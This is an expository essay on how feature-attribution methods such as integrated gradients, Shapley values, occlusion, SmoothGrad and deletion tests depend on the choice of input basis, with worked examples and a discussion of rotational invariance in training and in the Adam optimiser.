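The argument begins with path methods, which move from baseline to input along some curve and credit each feature with the output changes caused by that feature's own movement. IG uses a straight line. Another path method raises the features one at a time, so for two features the path has a corner. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, raising x₁ first gives x₁ no credit and x₂ all of it, while IG gives each half. A path is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction along it. The post uses a result from economics that every method satisfying the first four axioms is a monotone path method or a weighted average of several.

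The next step uses a test function that punishes detours. Measure coordinates from the baseline, with z₁ along the activation vector and the others perpendicular to it, and let the output be

z₁ × exp(−c(z₂² + … + zₙ²)), with c > 0

This forms a ridge that rises steadily along the straight line and falls away on both sides. Along the line, z₁ gets credit for the entire output. On any other path that is monotone in the original coordinates, z₁ never decreases either, but part of its movement happens off the ridge, where it gets less credit. The total credit is fixed, so some perpendicular direction must get the rest, which violates the axiom. Averaging over several paths does not remove the violation, because the perpendicular directions' combined credit is never negative on any path.

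With c = 1, a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), the output is √2 ≈ 1.41. If x₁ and x₂ rise one after the other, in either order, z₁ receives 1.21 of this and the perpendicular direction receives 0.20. Along the straight-line path, z₁ receives all 1.41.

### Recomputing the path or carrying it over

This calculation defines the path in the old axes and measures credit in the new ones. One can also apply the method from scratch in the new axes, as software would if given the rotated data. The axiom has very different consequences in the two cases.

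Suppose we recompute the path in the aligned basis, where the baseline is (0, 0, …, 0) and the input is (‖d‖, 0, …, 0). A coordinate that starts and ends at zero cannot move on a monotone path, since it would have to reverse direction to return to zero. Only the first coordinate moves, so every monotone path is the straight line. The rule that raises features one at a time then passes the test, as IG does, and the axiom excludes no monotone path method. The axiom adds nothing to what *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out about these methods: if only one feature differs from its baseline, that feature gets the entire change in output.

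If we carry the old path over instead, the axiom does select the straight line, as the ridge function shows. This requires the extra assumption that the choice of path should not depend on the axes, which also allows a shorter proof. If a rule gives the same curve in every orthonormal basis, and the curve is monotone in each of them, then it must be the straight line in the aligned basis, and therefore in all of them.

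The straight line is the only path that is monotone in every orthonormal basis, which is a sound argument that IG's path is special. But IG's attributions still depend on the basis. In the earlier example, the scores are (6, 4) in one basis and (10.5, −0.5) in another. The axiom specifies the scores only when one axis lies along the activation vector, and almost no basis that people use in practice has such an axis.

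### The theorem about paths

In economics, Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive methods for sharing costs are sums of path methods. Here x lists the demands of several people and f(x) is the cost of meeting them. Lundstrom and colleagues list the conditions: zero demand costs nothing, a larger demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. None of these conditions holds for neural networks in general, so the result should be applied to them with care. For example, a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and its attributions can be negative.

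Sundararajan and colleagues relied on the theorem in their original IG paper, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the resulting claim is false. Paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. For example, for the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), a path can raise x₁ to 2, then raise x₂ to 1, then return x₁ to 1. On this path x₂ gets a score of 2 and x₁ gets −1, which add up to the output of 1. No average of monotone paths can give x₁ a negative score here, because on positive inputs the model never decreases when either feature rises.

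They fix this by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For models with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. A version of this result covers ReLU networks, provided that the paths do not run along the kinks. As of 2022, it was not known whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods, monotone or not.

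The blog post's proof therefore needs this axiom too. The axiom is less obviously right for hidden layers than for costs, because a hidden neuron's activation can rise and then fall as a photograph changes along a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance, an existing method for scoring neurons, follows a non-monotone path of this kind, and they take this as a sign that such paths can be useful.

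The new axiom also depends on the coordinates. When both pixel values are positive, raising either one never decreases the output of the model left × right, so the axiom doesn't allow a negative score for either pixel. In sum and difference coordinates, the output falls as the difference grows with the sum held fixed, so the axiom allows the score of −1 that IG gives the difference.

Other arguments for the uniqueness of IG are of the same kind. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains counterexamples, in which paths are straight when interchangeable features have equal values and bend otherwise. Their *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restores uniqueness by also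 requiring affine scale invariance. Shifting and rescaling each feature can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones. The paths for all such pairs must therefore be shifted and stretched copies of a single path, so they cannot be straight for some pairs and bent for others.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise IG by how it treats products of powers. With a zero baseline, IG divides the output of such a product in proportion to the number of times each feature appears as a factor. It therefore divides x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ in the ratio 100 to 1, whereas Shapley values divide it equally. IG gives each pixel half of left × right. In the sum and difference coordinates, the same model is a difference of two squares, so IG credits the sum and the difference each with its own squared term. IG satisfies the axioms in both bases, but "interchangeable",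 "factor" and "feature" refer to different quantities in each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best for every purpose.

### One input and many

In the comments on the post, one of the Apollo Research authors acknowledged that, on a single input, the relevant direction in a layer is trivially the direction of the activation vector. Every activation vector would then become its own feature, which the author called "clearly nonsense". The score formula also gives the full total to an axis along the average gradient a, leaving nothing for the other axes, and gives more than the total to an axis halfway between a and d. So even on one input, the activation vector is not the only candidate.

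Research on the interaction basis, a set of directions computed from the network itself, measured how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact over a whole dataset. It combined the scores from different inputs by taking their root mean square, which the paper says gives up completeness. The total also then depends on the basis. For a dataset containing only the example with a = (3, 4) and d = (2, 1), the root mean squares are 6 and 4 in the original axes, and 10.5 and 0.5 after a 45-degree turn, so the total rises from 10 to 11. Averaging the signed scores would keep the total the same in every basis, but positive and negative scores could then cancel.

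The post also leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero and the average activation over the training data are both natural candidates. But passing one layer's average activation through the network usually does not produce the next layer's average activation, so the attributions would not add up correctly from layer to layer. Zero has a similar problem when a layer maps zero to a nonzero value, as sigmoid units do.

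A commenter objected to completeness itself, seeing no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and doubting that any sensible method could make the scores add up. One author replied tentatively that scores with no bound on their total hardly seem like attributions. The dispute matters for choosing between the methods because completeness is IG's main advantage over gradient times input. Gradient times input also gives everything to the axis along the activation vector, but its total is generally not the change in output. Completeness doesn't determine which axes to use, though, because (6, 4) and (10.5, −0.5) both add up to 10.

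## Where the axes enter other methods and the reading of maps

Gradients and integrated gradients (IG) give a direction the same score in every orthonormal basis that contains it, so a pixel whose axis stays in place keeps its score when the other axes rotate. Shapley values, a very common kind of attribution, lack this property. Whichever method produced a map, people usually then rank its features and keep or delete the top few, and these steps also depend on the axes.

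### Removing features

Occlusion resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the model's output drops. For the feature along a unit direction u, this removes the part of the difference d = x − x′ that lies along u, so the score is

f(x) − f(x − (u · d)u)

The occlusion formula for u does not involve the other axes, so u also gets the same score in every orthonormal basis that contains it. The total over all features can still change with the basis. Take the model left × right at the image (3, 1), with a black baseline. Removing either pixel lowers the output from 3 to 0, so each pixel scores 3 and the total is 6. If the features are instead the sum and difference of the pixels, removing the sum leaves (1, −1), whose output is −1, so the sum scores 4. Removing the difference leaves the flat image (2, 2), whose output is 4, so the difference scores −1 and the total is 3. The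 image (1, −1) also has a negative brightness, which no photograph contains.

Shapley values take account of combinations of missing features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting method baseline Shapley. Feature i gets the score

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

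where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i switches on.

The Shapley calculation runs the model on the corners of a box whose edges are parallel to the axes, with the baseline and the actual input at opposite corners. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a Shapley value as an average over paths along the edges of this box, whereas integrated gradients follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input. Rotating the axes leaves the diagonal in place but moves the other corners, so the Shapley calculation runs the model on different inputs.

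### A product of three features

For f = x₁x₂x₃, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, switching the features on one at a time leaves the output at 0 until the last one raises it to 1. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Now turn the first two axes by 45 degrees and leave the third alone. With z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and z₃ = x₃, the model becomes

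g = (z₁² − z₂²)z₃/2

and the input becomes (√2, 0, 1). Since z₂ is already at its baseline value, switching it on does nothing. The output reaches 1 once z₁ and z₃ are both on, and z₃ is the later of the two in half of the orders. The third feature's Shapley value is now 1/2, although its axis never moved.

The third feature's IG score is 1/3 in both cases. At a fraction α of the way from baseline to input, the derivative with respect to that feature is α² in either description, and the average of α² along the path is 1/3.

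| Method | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Scores for z₁, z₂, z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| IG | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In the original axes, the Shapley calculation includes inputs like (1, 0, 1), with only one of the first two features present. In the new axes, removing z₁ removes both of those features, so the third feature's contribution depends on the presence of one other feature instead of two. Rotating the first two axes by θ makes the third feature's Shapley value 1/3 + sin²(2θ)/6.

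Sundararajan and Najmi get the same 1/2 in a different way when they criticise Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network layer by layer. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, Deep SHAP gives half the output to x₃ and a quarter to each of x₁ and x₂.

The axes can also determine whether two methods disagree. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi report scores of 180 and 36 for IG, and 170 and 46 for Shapley. They find IG's scores a bit more principled because their ratio matches that of the inputs. In sum and difference coordinates, the two methods agree, because the model depends only on the sum and both assign it the full 216.

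### Groups of features and recoded features

When a rotation mixes features only within a group, IG leaves every score outside the group unchanged. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) proves this for any invertible linear change within a group, with or without a shift of origin. By completeness, the group's total stays the same too. The paper also shows that the group's total can change under baseline Shapley values, using a credit model in which one column counts payments under three months late and another counts those over three months late. A lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number over three months late. For a borrower with 40 late payments, all over three months late, the two columns together get about 1/2 of the output under the first system and about 2/3 under the second. This change is not a rotation, because the new axes are not perpendicular,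 but the cause is the same mixing of features.

Their remedy is to treat each group of features as a single player in the Shapley calculation. For the product x₁x₂x₃, the first two features together get 1/2 and the third gets 1/2, no matter how the first two axes are rotated. Nonlinear changes within a group also leave the grouped Shapley values unchanged, but they can change the group's IG total. In one of their examples, replacing a column by its ratio to another column in the group changed that total from 0.58 to 0.49.

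Recoding features separately, such as by taking the logarithm of one positive feature, leaves every corner of the Shapley box at the same input, so all baseline Shapley values stay the same. IG scores can change, because a straight line in the new coordinates passes through different inputs. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves a similar invariance for Shapley values that measure how much each variable contributes to the variance of the output. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, gives the underlying reason in an analysis of KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. KernelSHAP builds its test inputs by taking some columns from the person under study and the rest from a background example. Recoding a single column before or after combining them gives the same result, but this is not true of a rotation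 that mixes columns.

Recoding a single column is harmless only if it keeps all the information. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income model fixed and sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width. For one person, age fell from first to fifth place in the ranking of features. But in Patel's experiment with a different income model, binning age left the three highest-ranked features essentially unchanged, though age's own score often changed considerably.

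According to Sarpong and Commey, a Shapley value is underdetermined unless the researcher also states the value function, the rule that replaces missing features. The researcher should state the axes too, since they determine what it means for one feature to be missing while the others stay.

### Averaging over noise

Two images that look identical can have quite different gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, therefore added random noise to an image many times and averaged the gradients of the noisy copies. Beyond about 50 copies, they saw little further change. With unlimited copies, the result would be

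E[∇f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where E stands for the average and N(0, σ²I) is normal noise with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel, independent between pixels. This noise has no preferred direction. Rotating it gives noise with exactly the same distribution, so the averaged gradient in the new coordinates is Q times the old one, and SmoothGrad is equivariant. With a finite number of copies, the match is exact if the noise samples rotate along with the image. Drawing new samples adds only random error.

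In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) derived bounds suggesting that stronger smoothing (a larger σ) makes the map less sensitive to the choice of training data but moves it further from the unsmoothed gradient. They measured both effects by the Euclidean distance between signed maps. Rotation preserves this distance, so the trade-off is the same in every orthonormal basis.

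The usual way of choosing σ does depend on the axes. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting it to 10–20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. If two pixels can each take values from 0 to 1, their sum and difference coordinates (divided by √2, as before) run from −0.71 to 1.41. Applying the same rule to those coordinates would more than double the noise. One can avoid this by choosing σ in pixel coordinates and using the same value in the new coordinates.

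Other versions of the method lose equivariance altogether. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, found that SmoothGrad's standard setting pushed about 12.6% of pixel values outside the valid range. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, which is lower for pixels closer to either end of that range. The noise forms an ellipsoid whose axes are the pixel axes. Applying AdaptGrad in rotated coordinates would produce a different ellipsoid and average the gradient over different images. One could instead rotate the original ellipsoid by replacing its covariance matrix Σ with QΣQᵀ, but then each new feature would no longer have its own independent noise.

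Another variant squares the derivatives before averaging them. Suppose two noisy copies of the input have gradients (2, 1) and (0, 1). The averaged squares are 2 and 1, and they would be the same if the first gradient were (2, −1). After a 45-degree turn of the axes, however, the original pair gives 2.5 and 0.5, while the changed pair gives 0.5 and 2.5. The averaged squares, like a saliency map, omit the signs of the derivatives, so they aren't enough to calculate the map in the new axes.

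### Rankings and top-k selection

If pixel A has a saliency of 4 and pixel B a saliency of 3, then brightening A slightly changes the output more than brightening B by the same amount. This comparison holds in every basis, because the derivative along a fixed direction does not depend on the basis. Saying that A matters most is a stronger claim that does depend on the basis, because the axes determine which features A is compared with. For the model 3x₁ + 4x₂, the second feature has the larger derivative in the original axes, at 4, but the direction (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is not one of those axes, has a derivative of about 4.95.

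Many studies keep only the k features with the highest scores. For a single gradient with 10,000 components, the top 100 can hold anything from 1% to 100% of the squared length, depending on the rotation. The overlap between two such selections also depends on the rotation, as in the earlier example of the maps of 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 3x₁ − 4x₂.

Within a fixed basis, an experiment can test whether the ranking is informative. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, did this for pixels with a measure called DiffROAR. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their derivatives. They then made two new datasets, one with only the top k% of pixels in each image and one with only the bottom k%, setting all other pixels to zero. They trained new networks on each dataset because the original network had never seen images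 with most of their pixels missing. DiffROAR is the accuracy with the top pixels minus the accuracy with the bottom pixels, so it should be positive if large derivatives mark useful pixels.

The score for each setting is an average of five runs. Simple fully connected networks had positive scores on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, their scores were mostly no better than a random ranking's. For standard ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative when k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

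Networks did much better with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered, within a small limit, to make the network's errors as large as possible. The rankings improved whether the limit applied to each pixel separately or to the whole alteration's Euclidean length, which treats all directions alike.

These results concern pixel coordinates. Shah and colleagues masked each colour channel separately, so even rotating the colour axes could change which values they kept. Gradients with a negative score in the pixel basis could still have a positive score in another basis, where both the ranking and the masked images would be different.

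A second experiment in the paper depends less on the axes. In BlockMNIST, one half of each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other half a meaningless pattern, in random order. Blanking out the pattern almost never changed a network's answer, yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both halves feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also reflects where the digit appears in other images.

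Leakage provably occurs in a simplified version of the task. The input has several blocks, and a signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half of them. For a certain ideal classifier, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, the gradient has the same length in every block of the first half, even though only one contains the signal, and zero length in the others. Rotating the features within each block cannot change these lengths, so the result holds in many bases besides the original one, but a rotation that mixes blocks could change the lengths.

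### Sparsity

A sparse map, with a few high scores and many near zero, is easier to read than a dense one. Sparsity is often measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when one feature out of many has the entire total. As shown earlier, a suitable rotation can take any nonzero gradient to either extreme. Sparsity therefore reflects how well the gradient lines up with the chosen axes, and a model with a sparse map may be no simpler than one with a dense map.

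Training can make gradients sparse in a chosen basis. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, showed how adversarial training does this. If δ is a small alteration of the input, the training loss rises by approximately δ · ∇ℓ, where ℓ is the loss. When each pixel may change by at most ε, the worst alteration moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, for a total increase of

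ε (|∂ℓ/∂x₁| + … + |∂ℓ/∂xₙ|)

Training against such alterations therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, which favours gradients with many components near zero. This penalty depends on the pixel axes because the limit on δ confines it to a box with edges along those axes. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of δ instead, the increase would be ε times the length of the gradient, which is the same in every orthonormal basis.

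Gong and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using EfficientNet classifiers. They also tried an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, and a group penalty, which sums the lengths of the gradient over patches of the image. The table gives results for standard training and some of the other settings.

| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
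|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| Limit per pixel, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| Limit per pixel, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Elastic net, best DiffROAR | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |
| Group penalty, ε = 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |

A mild per-pixel limit made the maps sparser without hurting accuracy. The stronger limit gave the sparsest maps but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. DiffROAR also fell almost to its original level, so the extra sparsity did not make the ranking more useful.

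This training changes the model, unlike a rotation. The Gini and DiffROAR figures describe the new gradients only in pixel coordinates. Rotating the coordinates within a patch doesn't change the group penalty, which uses only the length of the gradient there, but it can change the Gini index in the table. A gradient concentrated on a few pixels would usually look dense in a basis made of sums and differences of pixels across the image.

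### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests are meant to measure whether an attribution has found the features the model uses. They reset features to the baseline in order of decreasing attribution and plot the model's output after each step. A small area under the curve is a good result because it means the output fell quickly. Insertion tests start from the baseline and restore the most important features first, so a large area is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that an insertion test is the same as a deletion test that removes the least important features first.

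The axes determine both the order in which features are deleted and what each deletion removes. For 3x₁ + 4x₂ at the input (2, 1), with a zero baseline and IG scores, the output starts at 10 and reaches 0 once both features are deleted. The table shows the result of the first deletion, converted back to the original coordinates.

| Axes turned by | IG scores | Input after one deletion | Output | Area under the curve |
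|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (6, 4) | (0, 1) | 4 | 4.5 |
| 26.6° | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 53.1° | (10, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2.5 |

The model, input and attribution method are the same in every row, but the deletion score improves from 4.5 to 2.5. In the second row, the first axis lies along the input, so one deletion erases the whole input. The same choice of axis has this effect for any model. If a photograph has 10,000 pixels, the baseline is black and the first axis points along the photograph, the first deletion blanks the image and the first insertion restores it. Both tests then give an almost ideal result that provides no information about the model.

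Deletions of the same size do not give comparable scores either. The first deletion removes an arrow of length 2 in both the first and third rows. In the third row, this arrow points along the gradient, the direction in which a change of a given size has the largest effect, and the resulting input has a negative coordinate. If the features were pixels, the test would measure the model's response to an impossible image.

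The choice of deletion units matters even when they are all ordinary image patches. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested one attribution method with different grids on 1,000 ImageNet images. A finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) adds that a map can get a better deletion score because of the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

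Researchers have nevertheless extended these tests beyond pixels. Kasmi and colleagues delete and insert wavelet coefficients, and *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) adapts the test to compare explanations of signals in time, frequency and both together. In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023), one method's rank among its competitors depended on whether the test used wavelets or pixels. Removing a wavelet coefficient changes a whole patch of pixels by different amounts, while removing a pixel leaves its neighbours untouched, so the two tests damage the image in different ways over the same number of steps.

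Deletion scores can still compare attribution methods that use the same features, baseline and steps. To compare explanations from different bases, one could fix a set of changes to the input in advance and check how well each explanation predicts their effects. For gradients, the prediction is the dot product of the signed gradient with the change. This number is the same in every orthonormal basis, so two descriptions of the same gradient would get the same result.

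## Is dependence on the basis a defect?

A rotation of the features can turn a map with one bright spot into a uniform grey, although the model stays the same. This suggests that feature scores are faulty explanations of a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model computes the same function in every basis.
2. An explanation of the function should depend only on the function.
3. Feature scores differ between bases.
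4. Therefore, feature scores do not explain the function alone.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Testing the premises

Changing the basis leaves the function the same if its inputs are photographs, but not if its inputs are lists of numbers. Given the list (3, 1), the two-pixel model 2 × left returns 6, but its version in sum and difference coordinates returns 5.66, because (3, 1) now describes a different photograph. One could reject the argument because the function on lists changes, but then storing the pixels in a different order would also change the function, which is hard to accept.

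Scores differ between bases because "the first feature" is a different quantity after a rotation. But the derivative along a fixed change to the input, such as brightening the left pixel, is the same in every basis. A feature's Shapley value is less stable, because it can change when only the other axes move.

The weakest premise is that an explanation should depend only on the function. Every saliency map also depends on a photograph and a class, and nobody calls this a defect, because the user chose both in order to ask about them. The choice of baseline is a closer parallel to the choice of basis. Sarpong and Commey describe a case where integrated gradients (IG) gave most features opposite signs when the baseline changed from zero to an average. They still regard baseline dependence as correct behaviour, unless the researcher leaves the baseline unstated or calls the scores canonical.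 *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) changed the baseline for a network that models the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos, and got markedly different maps. It says that "neither picture is wrong", because only the question being asked has changed.

The same reply applies to the choice of axes. Asking how much a pixel matters already means choosing the pixel basis, while asking about overall brightness means choosing a different one, so the two answers can differ without contradicting each other.

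Treating the basis as part of the question does not excuse every dependence on it, although it may seem to let one defend any arbitrary choice. "How much does the temperature matter?" is the same question in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so this defence does not cover gradient times input, which gives two different scores. A rotation does change the question, because it replaces the temperature with a mixture of temperature and something else. For Shapley values, the question has to include the whole list of features.

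Feature scores explain a function together with a list of features, and they are useful if someone has a reason to ask about those features.

### Features that can change separately

Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ from the readings of two thermometers in a factory. If a fault makes the second thermometer read 0.1 degrees too high, the output rises by 0.4. An engineer who wants to know which thermometer's fault would affect the output more needs one score per thermometer. The direction (x₁ + x₂)/√2 represents a different fault, in which both readings drift upwards together, and a score for it would be useful if the thermometers share a power supply.

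An editor can also retouch one pixel without changing its neighbours. Genes are harder to change independently. If a model's inputs are gene activity levels, switching off one gene often changes the activity of others. The experiment then changes several inputs at once, so the saliency score of the one gene does not predict how the model's output will change.

The test has to concern the things the inputs measure, because on a computer anyone can change one coordinate and hold the rest fixed in any basis. The test also allows more than one basis. Photo software has sliders for brightness and contrast, so the sum and difference of two pixels are as easy to alter as the pixels themselves.

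Word embeddings fail the test because no edit to a sentence changes only one coordinate of a word's embedding. Replacing the word changes nearly all of them. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks represent features, there is no reason to expect an embedding's axes to differ from any other directions. Researchers have to find interesting directions in other ways, such as subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman".

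Hidden layers raise the same problem, so Apollo Research wanted explanations of them that don't depend on coordinates. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues point out that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In one part of a transformer, for instance, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so the coordinates between them are arbitrary. They propose that a description is more likely to be interpretable if it is the same for all these equivalent settings. This is a reasonable working hypothesis, but it assumes that nothing in the network singles out particular coordinates.

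### Training on rotated data

A basis is privileged if the architecture, the training or the data single it out, not just the way the inputs are stored. This could be a reason to prefer the scores computed in that basis, even when the user has no features in mind.

Some training procedures have no such preference for the input axes. Imagine that one team trains a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every first-layer neuron, on photographs x. A second team trains the same kind of network on the rotated lists Qx. The first team's network begins by computing Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. If the second team starts with the weights WQᵀ, its network computes

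WQᵀQx = Wx

so everything after the first multiplication is the same in both networks. Let δ be the list of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the entries of Wx. The derivatives with respect to the weights then form the matrix δxᵀ for the first team and δ(Qx)ᵀ = δxᵀQᵀ for the second. With a step size η, one step of gradient descent gives the weights

W − ηδxᵀ and (W − ηδxᵀ)Qᵀ

The second team's weights are still the first team's weights times Qᵀ. The same holds after every later step, so the two trained networks give every photograph the same score.

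In practice, each team would choose its own starting weights. If both draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, WQᵀ is exactly as likely as W. The second team is then as likely to learn the rotated function as the first team is to learn the original. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) calls such learners rotationally invariant and includes neural networks initialized this way among them. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves the property for deep fully connected networks.

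Apart from differences caused by the random starting weights, retraining a model on rotated data has the same effect on a saliency map as rotating the axes of a fixed model. The data may still have special directions, such as pixels that are always black, but these rotate with the data.

A rotationally invariant learner cannot exploit the fact that only one of n features determines the label, because that fact depends on the choice of axes. Ng proved that for any such learner there is a problem of this kind where the number of training examples required grows at least in proportion to n. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, requires a number that grows only with the logarithm of n. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature among up to 1,000, the error rate stayed very low with the L1 penalty. It approached 50%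 with an L2 penalty, which uses the sum of squared weights and is rotationally invariant.

Li and colleagues give a simpler example. Each input has one nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. After d/2 examples in d dimensions, at least half of the positions have been zero in every example. An input whose nonzero entry is in one of these positions is perpendicular to every training example, and so is its negative. A rotationally invariant learner cannot distinguish the two, so it does no better than chance on them. A model that applies the same weight to every position can learn the task from a single example.

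### How the symmetry breaks

Convolutional networks share weights between positions in this way. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of neighbouring pixels, and the same weights apply to every patch. The coordinates of a randomly rotated photograph have no such neighbours. The earlier argument fails for convolutional networks because WQᵀ is generally not a convolution, so the second team's network cannot have those weights.

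The difference in performance can be large. In another task from Li and colleagues, the label depends on whether the first d/2 of the input's d coordinates have a larger sum of squares than the rest. With normally distributed inputs, any rotationally invariant learner needs on the order of d² examples, while a convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. Li and colleagues also trained networks to tell whether an image's red channel had a larger norm than its green channel. The convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones on both random images and photographs.

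Penalties and optimisers can break the symmetry without any change of architecture. An L1 penalty does so because the sum of absolute values changes under rotation, as it did for the gradient (3, 4). Li and colleagues list conditions under which training a fully connected network keeps each kind of symmetry:

| Change of input coordinates | Optimiser | Starting weights, first layer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
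| Reversing signs | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric about zero | L1, L2 and similar |
| Reordering features | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, same distribution | L1, L2 and similar |
| Any rotation | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent normal, same variance | L2 |
| Any invertible linear change | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps only the symmetries that at most reorder the values in a saliency map. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In its simplest form, SignGD, every weight moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss.

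Suppose the loss has the gradient (3, 4) with respect to two weights. Gradient descent moves them along (−3, −4), even if the axes are rotated. SignGD moves them along (−1, −1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is (4.95, 0.71) and SignGD again takes the step (−1, −1), but this is (0, −1.41) in the original coordinates, so only the second weight changes.

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied a small ReLU network that separates two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is bent. With Adam, the network learned a bent boundary from the original data, but after the data were rotated by only 5.6 degrees it learned a straight one, which was further from the best boundary than the straight line found by gradient descent. They also proved that with SignGD, for any rotation up to 45 degrees, there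 are datasets from which the network learns the same line, x₁ = −x₂. Every neuron's weights end up parallel to (1, 1), so the network's gradient is too. A saliency map would then give both features the same score because of the optimiser's axes.

DePavia and colleagues restore the symmetry by training in a basis computed from the loss L. They average the matrix ∇L∇Lᵀ over random weights and use the eigenvectors of the average as axes for the weights. The learned boundary then rotates with the data and stays bent. To get this result, they had to raise a constant in Adam's denominator from its usual value of about 10⁻⁸ to 3.

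Training large networks with Adam can also depend on the axes of their weights. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied random rotations to all the weights together during training. This slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 language model and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but barely affected a convolutional ResNet-50. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also found that GPT-2 did significantly worse after such a rotation.

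Rotating the input features has a narrower effect, because it only mixes weights that lead into the same first-layer neuron. When Maes and colleagues restricted their rotations to the incoming weights of each neuron, training did not slow down significantly. This is compatible with the result for points in a plane, since equally fast training can lead to a different function, but it doesn't show how strongly Adam ties the functions of large models to their input axes. Using a basis computed from each layer's gradients, and updated every 200 steps, improved GPT-2's training, so the stored axes are not the best ones for Adam.

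### Neurons as axes

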